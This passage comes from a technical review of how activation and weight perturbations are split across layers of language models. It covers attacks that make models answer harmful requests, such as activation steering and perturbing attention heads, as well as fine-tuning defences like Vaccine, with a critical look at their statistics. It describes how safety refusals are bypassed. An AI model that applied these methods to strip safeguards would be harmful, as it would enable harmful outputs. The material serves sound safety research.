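*Vaccine* uses only the first-order formula and computes its perturbation in one step. Huang and colleagues describe latent adversarial training as solving the same optimisation problem with PGD, although Casper and colleagues' version has a single perturbation at one point in the model. Huang and colleagues leave open whether PGD's extra steps are worth the added computation.

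## Which layers react most strongly to a perturbation?

The best way to split a perturbation budget across layers depends on how sensitive each layer is. Researchers usually measure this by perturbing one layer at a time and comparing the effects on the model's output. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to safety behaviour. Its Activation Steering Attack changes the activations at a single layer to test whether the model then complies with a harmful request.

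### The Activation Steering Attack

Gu and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Some were base models, which are trained only to continue text. Others were instruct or chat models, which are also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each of the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, the researchers made one attempt at every layer of every model. The models have 432 layers in total, which gave 43,200 attempts. A separate language model, QwQ-32B, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

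Each attempt added a vector to the activation at the chosen layer before the model generated each new token. In the random version, the vector's entries came from a Gaussian distribution. In the gradient version, the entries were the signs of the gradient of the loss on a compliant answer, computed once rather than refined step by step as in PGD. Both versions rescaled the entries to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation's entries.

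The study summarises the results for each model in two numbers. The peak-layer success rate is the share of prompts that succeed at the model's most vulnerable layer. The any-layer success rate is the share that succeed at one or more layers. Suppose researchers try four prompts at three layers, and only one prompt succeeds at each layer, a different one each time. The peak-layer rate is then 25% and the any-layer rate is 75%.

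Gu and colleagues report both versions of the attack for four models:

| Model | Random, peak layer | Random, any layer | Gradient, peak layer | Gradient, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (base) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

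Without a perturbation, the instruct models rarely gave unsafe answers. Using the gradient doubled the peak-layer rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but slightly lowered it for its base version.

It is unclear why the gradient helped. The paper's formula adds the gradient of the loss on a compliant answer, which for a small perturbation would make compliance less likely. Either the formula lacks a minus sign or the perturbation is too large for the first-order estimate to apply. The results therefore show that these directions usually work better than random ones, but not that gradient norms predict which layers are most vulnerable.

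### How much the success rates reveal

An any-layer rate of 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct means 96 of the 100 prompts produced an unsafe answer in at least one of 32 attempts. The rate for a single attempt could be far lower. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the any-layer rate would be 1 − 0.9³², or about 0.97. The attempts are not independent, because many of the same prompts succeed at several layers, so the average success rate per attempt is probably above 10%.

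The study's benchmark contains 4,862 attempts, from eight of the models, that turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. That is roughly 16% of the 29,600 attempts on those models, which have 296 layers in total and were tested with 100 prompts per layer. The count leaves out prompts that a model already answered unsafely without any perturbation, which are more common for base models.

The any-layer rate is realistic for an attacker who can check each answer and try again at another layer. It does not measure the success of a multi-layer attack, because each attempt perturbed only one layer. It also makes some comparisons uneven. In another experiment, GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of text to the prompt, succeeded on 14% of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Combining it with the Activation Steering Attack raised the rate to 93%, but this counts success at any layer, whereas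 GCG alone does not involve a choice of layer.

The peak-layer rate has a milder form of the same problem, because it is the highest of 32 noisy measurements. If the true success rate were 0.35 at every layer, the highest measured rate would still be about 0.45 by chance, assuming 100 prompts per layer and independent errors. Every layer receives the same prompts, so the errors are related and the real inflation is probably smaller.

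Repeating the random attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three random seeds gave peak-layer rates of 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65. These rates span 23 percentage points, more than half of the gradient version's 41-point advantage in the table, though Gu and colleagues do not consider this variation substantial. The any-layer rate varied much less, from 0.92 to 0.98, partly because it is close to its maximum.

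Errors by the judge add more uncertainty. QwQ-32B agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of 100 answers, more than either of the other two judges compared. A prompt counts as broken if the judge flags even one of 32 attempts, so if it wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, independently each time, about 81% of prompts with no unsafe answers would still count as broken. Few prompts count as broken for unperturbed instruct models, which suggests that the judge rarely flags an ordinary refusal, but a perturbed model may produce stranger text that is harder to classify.

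Gu and colleagues' rescaling makes each perturbation exactly as long as the activation it is added to, although they describe the perturbations as small. A vector with d entries has squared length d × (mean² + standard deviation²), so matching the mean and standard deviation also matches the length. Each perturbation's relative size is therefore 100%, around 200 times the half-percent differences that Shi and colleagues measured between graphics processors.

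If the activation's entries average close to zero, a random vector of this length is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees. The attack also repeats the perturbation for every generated token. Over 50 tokens with activations of similar length, the perturbations' combined norm is about seven times that of a single one. Success rates generally rose with answer length.

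The rescaling helps keep the output readable. Gu and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for text that a model finds less probable. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average perplexity was about 890 for the original answers, 700 with rescaled perturbations and 623,000 with unscaled ones. Rescaling made little difference for the Qwen models, probably because of the size of their activations. An unscaled Gaussian vector with 4,096 entries has a length of about 64, which could be very large compared with a typical Llama activation but modest compared with a Qwen one.

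Using perturbations of the same relative size also makes the comparison between layers fairer, since activation norms grow with depth. But the ranking of layers at a relative size of 100% may not hold at around 1%, the size that matters to an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

### Are the middle layers the most sensitive?

For six models, Gu and colleagues list the layer with the highest success rate on the test portion of their benchmark. With layers numbered from 0, the instruct models peaked at layer 9 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, layer 14 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The base versions peaked later, at layers 17, 27 and 23 respectively. Layer 27 is the last layer of the Qwen model, so sensitivity is not always greatest in the middle.

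Most of these peaks are also rather flat. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 0.35 both at the peak and at the best nearby layers on either side. Only Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had a pronounced peak, at 0.36, compared with 0.20 just before it and 0.30 just after. In all six models, the peak moved to a different layer after a short period of Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, a defence that trains the model on perturbed activations, so a model's architecture alone does not determine which layer is most vulnerable.

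Results from steering refusal are partly consistent with a peak in the middle layers. Khan and colleagues' directions worked far more reliably at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B than at layer 36, though the perturbations at layer 36 may have been relatively smaller. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In two models of the LLaDA family, steering weakened safety mainly at certain intermediate-to-late layers and a few token positions. In a third model, MMaDA, it weakened safety broadly across layers and positions, with no clear peak.

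For behaviours other than refusal, the best layer to steer varies with the concept. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, studied 20 concepts, such as apathy and a tendency to describe everything in terms of cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Rank-1 steering adds one direction, scaled by a coefficient, to the activations at one layer. To find the direction for a concept, they subtracted the activations of answers that do not express it from those of answers that do, and averaged 500 of these differences. They then searched for the layer and coefficient whose results a judge model scored highest.

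The best layer differed between concepts and between models, so testing every concept at one fixed layer can make a workable direction look useless. Some concepts gave good results across many neighbouring layers and coefficients, while others worked only in a narrow range, and a small change in either setting sharply reduced their score.

Robertson and colleagues used activations from the end of the prompt to measure how closely the 500 differences pointed in the same direction at each layer. Layers with high agreement were more likely to allow effective steering. When they searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to reach 95% of the best score found in a run. The best score barely changed on average, but results were noticeably worse for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points on a 100-point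 scale.

These experiments find layers where steering works well at some strength, but they don't compare layers using perturbations of the same size. The coefficient multiplies an average difference vector whose length varies by layer, so the same coefficient can produce perturbations of different sizes. The experiments also aim for a coherent answer that expresses the concept, while an adversary may not care about coherence.

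*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the weights and finds a different kind of layer profile. The method is a defence for models that have lost their safety behaviour during fine-tuning on data that includes harmful examples. It changes the fine-tuned weights in the direction that most increases the loss on harmful answers, making such answers less likely. The change is proportional to the gradient, with one norm limit for all the weights, so layers with larger gradients receive larger changes, as in the best split of a joint budget.

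Wang and colleagues compared the layers by adding up the absolute changes to the weights in each one. The changes were largest in the early layers of Llama2-7B and in the middle and final layers of Gemma2-9B. In Qwen2-7B, they increased gradually up to the last layer. These results describe sensitivity to weight changes, and a layer whose weights have a large effect on safety may not be the layer where adding an activation vector has the largest effect.

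Researchers have also found adversarial text by targeting a chosen hidden layer. In *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023) searched for triggers, short pieces of text that cause errors on many different inputs, by trying to disturb such a layer. On three transformer models and three language-understanding datasets, their triggers transferred better between models than those from a standard method, with an average gain of 9.3% in the fooling rate. The final attack changed only the text, so this is evidence that a hidden layer can be a useful target when searching for triggers, not evidence about the effects of perturbing activations directly.

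The evidence that middle layers are the most sensitive is strongest for refusal in instruct models with a few billion parameters, under large perturbations at a single layer. Even this evidence comes from a handful of models. The pattern does not extend reliably to base models, other concepts or weight changes, and the studies above do not establish it for perturbations of around 1%.

### Plateaus and thresholds

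Small and large perturbations may behave differently because a model's response is often far from linear. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step they ran the rest of the model and measured the change in its final activation. When the prompts had dissimilar meanings, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. When the prompts were similar, the change was closer to a straight line.

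Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions, areas of activation space where small changes have little effect on the output. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and in models with more training. Untrained models responded almost linearly. In most measurements, the researchers perturbed the activation after the first layer, but a smoother jump also appeared in one model with 1.5 billion parameters when they perturbed it after layer 7.

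Other researchers call the flat parts activation plateaus. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) examined how they form in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model. The more layers an altered activation passed through, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the jump between them. The plateaus remained when the researchers held the outputs of the attention blocks fixed, but disappeared when they held the outputs of the MLP blocks fixed. The MLPs in successive layers thus appear to dampen small changes gradually, with earlier layers having a somewhat stronger effect than later ones.

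In that model, later layers damp a small perturbation most when it starts at an early layer, but one that crosses a boundary early can have a large effect. A perturbation near the end is damped less, but fewer layers remain to turn it into different behaviour. This could help explain why middle layers are sometimes the best target, though Shinkle and Heimersheim did not test attacks or refusal.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, usually at layer 2, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, whereas Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as an exception to their own findings. The two studies used different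 procedures, so it is unclear whether the results conflict.

The direction made a very large difference. By one measure of the change in output probabilities, the most responsive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. The researchers then compared directions likely to represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two such directions. They scaled each direction by the amount needed to cross the threshold on its own. With a and b for the scaled amounts in a mixture, the points where the response crossed the threshold fitted the equation

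aᵖ + bᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions crosses the threshold at the same Euclidean length as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture must be longer. The median p was 2.3 for directions built from contrasting prompts and about 2.0 for random ones. At p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% longer.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take this as evidence that models correct errors while preserving meaningful features. They acknowledge other explanations, including general robustness acquired in training and a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards typical ones. The result concerns mixtures of directions at one layer, so it does not measure the effect of dividing a perturbation between layers.

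A threshold can nevertheless favour concentrating the perturbation in one layer. Suppose an attack works only if the accumulated perturbation reaches length 1. A single perturbation of length 1 is just enough. Four perturbations of length 0.5, each at a different layer, have the same joint norm, and they add up to 2 if they all point in the same direction and nothing weakens them along the way. But if the model removes each one before the next arrives, the accumulated length never exceeds 0.5 and the attack fails. When they point in the same direction, the four perturbations reach the threshold only if at least about 54% of the accumulated perturbation survives from one perturbed layer to the next.

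Under a sum-of-norms budget of 1, the four perturbations would each have length 0.25. They could reach the threshold only if there were no damping, so concentrating the perturbation is safer than spreading it. Because damping seems to build up over many layers, an attacker who spreads it anyway might do better with neighbouring layers than with widely separated ones. This calculation assumes a constant survival rate, but real damping depends on the size and direction of the perturbation.

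Plateaus also make gradients less reliable for choosing layers. The gradient at an unperturbed activation measures the slope of the plateau and may give little indication of how far away the boundary is. Two layers with equally small gradients could therefore need perturbations of very different sizes to cross their boundaries.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also counteract a change made earlier. Researchers have observed this in ablation experiments, which remove one component's contribution, for example by replacing its output with an average value. Removing an output is equivalent to adding its negative to the residual stream, so an ablation is a kind of internal perturbation, though not one optimised to cause a particular failure.

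In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer changed its output to compensate. Ablating a layer typically affected only a small number of later layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation across several model families and sizes when they ablated individual attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. This compensation was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. Part of it came from the final normalisation, whose scaling changed when the head's contribution disappeared, and part from small groups of neurons.

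Compensation gives an attacker a reason to perturb several layers. Suppose a perturbation of length 1 at an early layer would cause a failure if a later layer didn't cancel 40% of it. Using the early layer alone, the attacker would need a length of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The attacker could instead keep the original perturbation and add one of length 0.4 after the compensating layer to restore what that layer removed. The joint norm would be √(1 + 0.16), or about 1.08.

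However, if a vector added after the compensating layer can produce the whole effect, a single perturbation of length 1 there is smaller still. The best split in this example uses lengths of 0.44 early and 0.74 late, with a joint norm of 0.86. Most of the perturbation moves to the later layer, and the remaining benefit of splitting is the one that any joint budget provides. Compensation favours perturbing several layers most strongly when the early perturbation must pass through intermediate layers to have its effect, and a late perturbation can therefore protect it but not replace it.

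For small perturbations, the gradient already includes compensation, and PGD recomputes the gradient as the perturbation grows. Rushing and Nanda found that compensation varies greatly between prompts, so a split across layers that works well on one prompt may work poorly on another.

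## How do published methods choose layers and set their shares?

Any method that perturbs several layers needs a rule for choosing them and dividing the perturbation among them. Three related defences use such rules during training, so their results measure how well the trained model keeps its safety behaviour rather than how much damage the perturbation does. A study of attacks on attention heads directly compares two other rules. An attack on image classifiers uses a rule that might carry over to layers under certain conditions.

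### Shares proportional to the gradient

Vaccine, a defence by Huang and colleagues, splits a joint budget in proportion to the gradient norm at each layer, which is the best split for small perturbations. It is meant for fine-tuning services, where a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests and then lets customers train it further on their own data. A small share of harmful examples in that data can weaken the refusals.

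Huang and colleagues ran the same safety prompts through a model before and after such fine-tuning and measured the L2 distance between the two sets of activations. The distance grew with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. They conjecture that this drift causes the loss of safety, so Vaccine trains the model to give safe answers while a perturbation pushes its activations away from their usual values.

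Each training step takes a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers and a budget ρ. It then runs the model forwards and backwards twice:

1. The first run computes the gradient of the loss at the output of every attention layer. From these gradients, Vaccine calculates one perturbation per layer, with a joint norm of exactly ρ.
2. The second run processes the same batch with these perturbations in place and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The optimiser uses this gradient to update the weights.

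Vaccine then discards the perturbations and computes new ones for the next batch. Adding a vector to the output of an attention layer has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream just before the MLP, so the theory for the residual stream applies here too.

The main test used Llama2-7B and 1,000 fine-tuning examples from a task of classifying film reviews by sentiment. A moderation model then checked the fine-tuned model's answers to 500 new harmful instructions, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers it classed as unsafe. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the score was 52.6 after ordinary safety training and 42.8 after Vaccine. When 20% were harmful, the scores were 60.0 and 56.6. Accuracy on the customer's task averaged 94.4% after ordinary training and 93.4% after Vaccine.

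The benefit also depended on the task. Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 67.8 to 54.0 when the customer's data consisted of general instructions, but only from 68.4 to 65.0 for mathematics problems. With 500 test instructions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about three points, treating the scores as independent. The largest improvements far exceed this, but the smallest could be noise.

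The size of the budget mattered too. In a test with 10% harmful examples, budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 gave harmful scores between 54.4 and 56.8, about the same as the 55.2 after ordinary training. A budget of 10 lowered the score to 44.2 but also reduced task accuracy to 89.0%.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the gradient-based perturbations with Gaussian noise, which gave a much worse trade-off between safety and accuracy. Noise with a variance of 0.01 gave a harmful score of 53.6 and a task accuracy of 69.6%, whereas gradient-based perturbations with a budget of 5 gave a harmful score of 46.2 and an accuracy of 92.8%. Much stronger noise reduced the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy fell to 46.6%.

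This comparison does not show that proportional shares are better than equal ones. A test of the shares would keep the gradient directions and the joint norm fixed and change only the length of each layer's perturbation. Switching to noise also changes the directions, and the noise levels are variances, which do not correspond to the values of ρ.

The second run roughly doubles the training time. On Llama2-7B, a step took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37. Memory use rose only from 38.45 GB to 38.57 GB, so storing a perturbation for every layer takes little extra memory.

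### Sampling a few layers at each step

Perturbing every layer may not be the best choice. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied Vaccine's perturbations to different numbers of layers, starting from the first. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.60, with about 20 layers, compared with 23.75 with all 32. They also found that the gradient norms on harmful answers were relatively small in the last ten layers.

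Vaccine's formula gives each layer a share proportional to its gradient, so a layer with a small gradient receives a small perturbation. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the perturbation as uniform across layers, and they conclude that it is too strong in layers that are irrelevant to safety. If the last 12 of 32 layers had gradient norms a quarter as large as the others, Vaccine would put less than 4% of the squared budget into those 12 layers. Leaving them out would lengthen the other perturbations by only about 2%.

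A change that small seems unlikely to lower the harmful score by nine points. Vaccine sets its shares using gradients on safe answers, and one possible explanation is that these are larger in the late layers than the gradients Liu and colleagues plotted for harmful answers. Variation between training runs may also have contributed. Late layers with small gradients may still be important, because their activations tend to be larger.

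Targeted Vaccine selects layers at random, with higher odds for those with larger gradients. Besides the safe answers that Vaccine uses, it needs a small set of harmful prompts with harmful answers, 200 in the experiments. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the gradient norm at each layer on a batch of harmful answers. Divide each norm by the sum of the norms to get the layer's sampling probability.
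2. At each training step, draw a fixed number of layers using these probabilities. The default in the experiments was 8.
3. Compute gradients on a batch of safe answers and split the budget ρ among the sampled layers in proportion to their gradient norms.
4. Run the batch again with the perturbations in place, and update the weights of the sampled layers only. The other layers stay frozen for that step.
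5. Recompute the sampling probabilities after a set number of steps, because training changes the gradients.

In the invented three-layer model from the theory, the gradient norms are 12, 4 and 3. If the method samples two different layers and the gradient norms are the same on safe and harmful answers, it includes the early layer in about 92% of steps. When it samples the early and middle layers, their perturbations have lengths of 0.95 and 0.32 for a budget of 1. In the roughly 8% of steps that leave out the early layer, the middle and late layers receive 0.80 and 0.60, compared with 0.31 and 0.23 under Vaccine.

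Averaged over many steps, the early layer gets 84% of the squared budget, compared with 85% under Vaccine. Sampling therefore hardly changes the average allocation in this example. It mainly makes the allocation vary more from step to step, so less sensitive layers sometimes receive large perturbations.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama2-7B with different percentages of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data:

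| Training method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | 10% | 20% | 40% | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 14.37 | 30.94 | 71.89 | 79.24 | 33.76 |
| Vaccine | 9.18 | 23.75 | 45.71 | 59.88 | 34.25 |
| Targeted Vaccine | 4.39 | 14.97 | 30.34 | 48.30 | 23.45 |

Average task accuracy was 94.4% with ordinary training, 91.6% with Vaccine and 92.0% with Targeted Vaccine. The harmful scores for ordinary training are quite different from those in Huang and colleagues' study, partly because the two studies used different safety data and training settings. Results can therefore be compared only within each study.

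The advantage over Vaccine varied by model. On Gemma-2-2B, the harmful score fell from 34.13 to 25.55. On Vicuna-7B it fell only from 4.59 to 4.02, and on Qwen2-7B from 2.70 to 2.40. Ordinary safety training already gave a score of 2.59 on Qwen2-7B, which left little room for improvement.

Sampling more than 8 layers made little difference to the harmful score. The score was 20.36 with 5 sampled layers and between 14.17 and 15.77 with 8 to 17, with no clear trend in that range. Memory use rose from 20.97 GB with 5 layers to 29.97 GB with 17.

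Targeted Vaccine used about 32% less memory than Vaccine, so it can run on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB. Nearly all of this saving comes from freezing layers. Vaccine needed only 0.49 GB more than ordinary training, so removing every perturbation would have saved at most that much. Targeted Vaccine used over 10 GB less than ordinary training because it does not store the activations, gradients and optimiser data needed to train the frozen layers. An attacker who does not change the weights would gain nothing from freezing layers.

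Freezing also makes the safety result harder to interpret. Targeted Vaccine differs from Vaccine in which layers it perturbs, which layers it trains and whether it uses harmful answers, so the perturbation's allocation alone may not explain the lower scores. A better test would train the same sampled layers in two runs, perturbing only those layers in one run and all layers in the other.

### The same norm at every layer

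Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Vaccine with Booster, a defence that trains the weights to respond less to a simulated harmful update. They call the combination VaccineBooster. They describe its activation perturbations as following Vaccine, but their formula allocates the budget differently. With gₗ for the gradient at layer l, the formulas are

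Vaccine: δₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖(g₁, …, gₖ)‖

VaccineBooster: δₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖gₗ‖.

Vaccine divides each layer's gradient by the norm of all the layers' gradients together, so ρ limits the whole perturbation. VaccineBooster divides each layer's gradient by its own norm, so every layer gets a perturbation of length ρ.

VaccineBooster's joint norm over k layers is ρ√k. In a 32-layer model, its default ρ of 2 gives a joint norm of about 11.3, whereas the same setting in Vaccine gives 2. To match Vaccine's joint norm, VaccineBooster would need a ρ of about 0.35. Copying a value of ρ from one method to the other changes the size of the perturbation by a factor of nearly six.

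Both formulas are valid, VaccineBooster's for separate caps and Vaccine's for a joint budget. Akram and colleagues say they normalise so that perturbation strength does not depend on gradient size. Vaccine's total strength does not depend on it either, since doubling every gradient leaves both formulas' perturbations unchanged. Normalising each layer separately also gives a layer where the loss is almost flat as long a perturbation as the most sensitive layer.

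A VaccineBooster training step takes about four forward and backward passes. Two use harmful answers to estimate how quickly a harmful update would take effect, and two use safe answers to compute and apply the activation perturbations.

Akram and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with VaccineBooster and with each of its components alone, then fine-tuned each model on 500 harmful examples. They tested each model on ten harmful prompts, all of which it had refused before the fine-tuning. The model trained with VaccineBooster still refused two, the model trained with only the Vaccine component refused three, and the model trained with only the Booster component refused five. OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text from 0 to 1, with lower scores for safer text, gave their answers average scores of 0.315, 0.411 and 0.401, respectively.

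With ten prompts, each answer changes the refusal rate by ten percentage points. When Akram and colleagues repeated the VaccineBooster run with identical settings, the model refused four prompts instead of two. They calculate that the difference between five refusals and two is not statistically significant and call the result an observed pattern. Varying ρ produced the clearest trend. Raising it from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, though the scores in between did not fall steadily.

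The experiment also does not compare the two allocation rules. The paper gives only one formula for the activation perturbation, so the Vaccine component alone probably used the same fixed norm at each layer rather than the original Vaccine's proportional shares.

### Equal quotas or one global pool

In *Depth Charge*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked three open-weight chat models by perturbing selected attention heads, and compared two ways of distributing those heads over the layers. Both start from a ranking of the heads by their importance to the model's safety behaviour.

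With quotas, the attack selects the same fraction α of heads in every layer. If layer l has nₗ heads, the number selected is

kₗ = ⌊α nₗ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a global pool, the attack selects the highest-ranked fraction α of all the heads in the model, wherever they are. Suppose a model has two layers with four heads each, and α is one half. The quotas select two heads in each layer, while the pool selects the four highest-ranked heads, which could all be in one layer.

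Wu and colleagues tested both rules with the ranking used in their final attack and with one alternative. The table gives the attack success rate, as scored by the judge model Llama-Guard-3-8B. JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct each contain 100 harmful requests.

| Model and test set | Final ranking, quotas | Final ranking, pool | Alternative ranking, quotas | Alternative ranking, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
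| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MaliciousInstruct | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, JailbreakBench | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MaliciousInstruct | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-7B, JailbreakBench | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-7B, MaliciousInstruct | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

With the final ranking, quotas beat the pool in all six cases, by about 8 percentage points on average. Half of that average comes from one case, Llama-3.1-8B on MaliciousInstruct, where the gap is 25 points. With the alternative ranking, the average gap is less than 1 point. The advantage of quotas therefore seems to depend on the ranking. Spreading the heads evenly may mainly protect against a ranking that puts too many of the wrong heads at the top.

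The samples are also small, with 100 prompts per test set. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is about 5 or 6 points. The 25-point gap is more than four times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The other gap for Llama-3.1-8B, 9 points, is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. Both rules were tested on the same prompts, so a paired analysis could be more precise, but it would need the results for each prompt.

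Wu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of where the pool places the perturbation. When comparing the two rules, they write that the pool concentrates it in early layers and neglects safety-critical heads in deeper ones. In a later analysis, they write that the pool with the final ranking concentrates large perturbations in deeper layers as the selected fraction shrinks. Both could be true if they refer to different fractions, or if one refers to the number of heads and the other to the size of the changes. But they do not reconcile the two accounts, so it is unclear whether quotas helped by adding early layers or late ones.

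Quotas and pools also limit the number of perturbed heads but not the norm of the perturbation, so two attacks that change the same number of heads can differ in joint norm. Wu and colleagues found that the change per head grew when they selected fewer heads. The success rates can therefore be used to compare ways of choosing locations, but not to determine which rule does more damage at an equal joint budget.

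### Importance under a shared budget with local limits

The rules described so far use a joint budget, a cap at each layer or a number of heads. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) studies an L1 budget, which limits the sum of absolute changes, combined with a cap on each individual change. Its method attacks image classifiers, so it divides the perturbation among pixel values rather than layers.

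On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, the average change could be at most 4, and the cap on each change was around 12. The budget was therefore large enough to push about a third of the values to their caps, and the attack had to choose which ones. The allocation rule works as follows:

1. On the unperturbed image, compute the gradient of the correct class's score. The average absolute gradient over the three colours at each location measures that location's importance.
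2. Trim extreme values and rescale the importance map so that its average is 1. Call the importance of value i Mᵢ.
3. Add a reward to the attack's objective, proportional to the sum of (Mᵢ − 1)|δᵢ| over all values.
4. Optimise the combined objective for 50 steps, bringing the perturbation back within all the limits after each one.

Subtracting 1 turns the reward into a penalty wherever importance is below average. This pushes the perturbation towards important locations without making it larger everywhere. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the attack succeeded on 19.6% of images with this reward, 10.2% without it, and 3.9% with a version that did not subtract 1.

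Shirian and Vadaei compared their attack with three others under the same limits, on ten combinations of model and dataset. Their attack had the highest success rate in every case, 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points above the best alternative. It placed 19% to 30% of the total perturbation in the most important tenth of locations, while the other attacks placed about 11% there, close to the 10% that an even spread would give.

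Part of the improvement came from making the perturbation less even. On CIFAR-10, a randomly shuffled importance map raised the success rate from 10.2% to 14.2%, and even a reversed map raised it to 14.5%. The correct map added about another five points. However, concentrating the perturbation too much lowered the success rate, which fell from 20.6% to 14.7% when the researchers increased the weight of the reward beyond its best value.

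The comparison attacks were also not the strongest available. L1-APGD, an attack designed for L1 budgets, did better than importance guidance in all three cases where Shirian and Vadaei adapted it to the same limits. It succeeded on 32.6% of images for a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 18.0% for importance guidance, and on 69.0% compared with 36.0% for a model trained on the larger ImageNet dataset. Importance guidance therefore improves attacks that spread an L1 budget too evenly, but a better optimiser can raise the success rate more.

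Applying the rule to a language model would mean replacing the size of each pixel change with the norm of each layer's perturbation. The limits would then be a budget for the sum of the norms and a cap on the norm at each layer. For small perturbations, the best split fills the most sensitive layer to its cap, then the next most sensitive, until the budget runs out. With gradient norms of 12, 4 and 3, a budget of 1 and a cap of 0.6 at each layer, the early layer gets 0.6 and the middle layer gets 0.4. The estimated gain is 7.2 + 1.6 = 8.8. An even split would give 6.3, and putting the whole budget in the early layer would give 12 if there were no cap.

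The image results would carry over only if the attacker faced a sum-of-norms budget and the importance scores had comparable units. Under a joint budget, proportional shares are better than filling one layer at a time. Pixel values all have the same range, but under a limit on relative size the attacker would have to multiply each layer's gradient norm by its activation norm to make the scores comparable.

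The gradients from the unperturbed run would also have to remain informative at the size of the actual perturbation. This is doubtful because of activation plateaus, where the gradient can be small even near a boundary. A map computed only once could become outdated as early perturbations change the later gradients, though an attacker could recompute it after each step.

Even if these conditions hold, the benefit might be smaller than for images. An image has thousands of values to choose from, while a typical model of this size has about 30 layers. An attacker could rank the layers from one backward pass, or try several splits, without adding a reward to the objective.

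### Limits and costs

Some methods set the allocation without using gradients, for example by perturbing evenly spaced layers during latent adversarial training or by fixing each layer's share along a Gaussian curve over depth. The table lists what each of the rules above limits, how it allocates the perturbation and how much compute it needs.

| Rule | What it limits | Allocation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
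| Vaccine (Huang and colleagues) | Joint norm over all attention layers | Proportional to each layer's gradient norm | Two forward and backward runs per training step instead of one, and about 0.1 GB more memory on Llama2-7B |
| Targeted Vaccine (Liu and colleagues) | Joint norm over the sampled layers | Random choice weighted by gradient norm, then proportional shares | Two runs per step plus periodic scoring on harmful answers, with about 10 GB less memory than ordinary training because of frozen layers |
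| VaccineBooster (Akram and colleagues) | Norm at each attention layer | The same length at every layer | About four runs per step, two of them for the Booster component |
| Quotas or global pool (Wu and colleagues) | Number of attention heads | The same fraction of heads in every layer, or the highest-ranked heads anywhere | One ranking of the heads for either rule |
| Importance guidance (Shirian and Vadaei) | Sum of absolute changes, with a cap on each pixel value | More to locations with above-average gradients | One extra backward run per attack, 51 instead of 50 |

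## Does spreading a perturbation make an attack cheaper?

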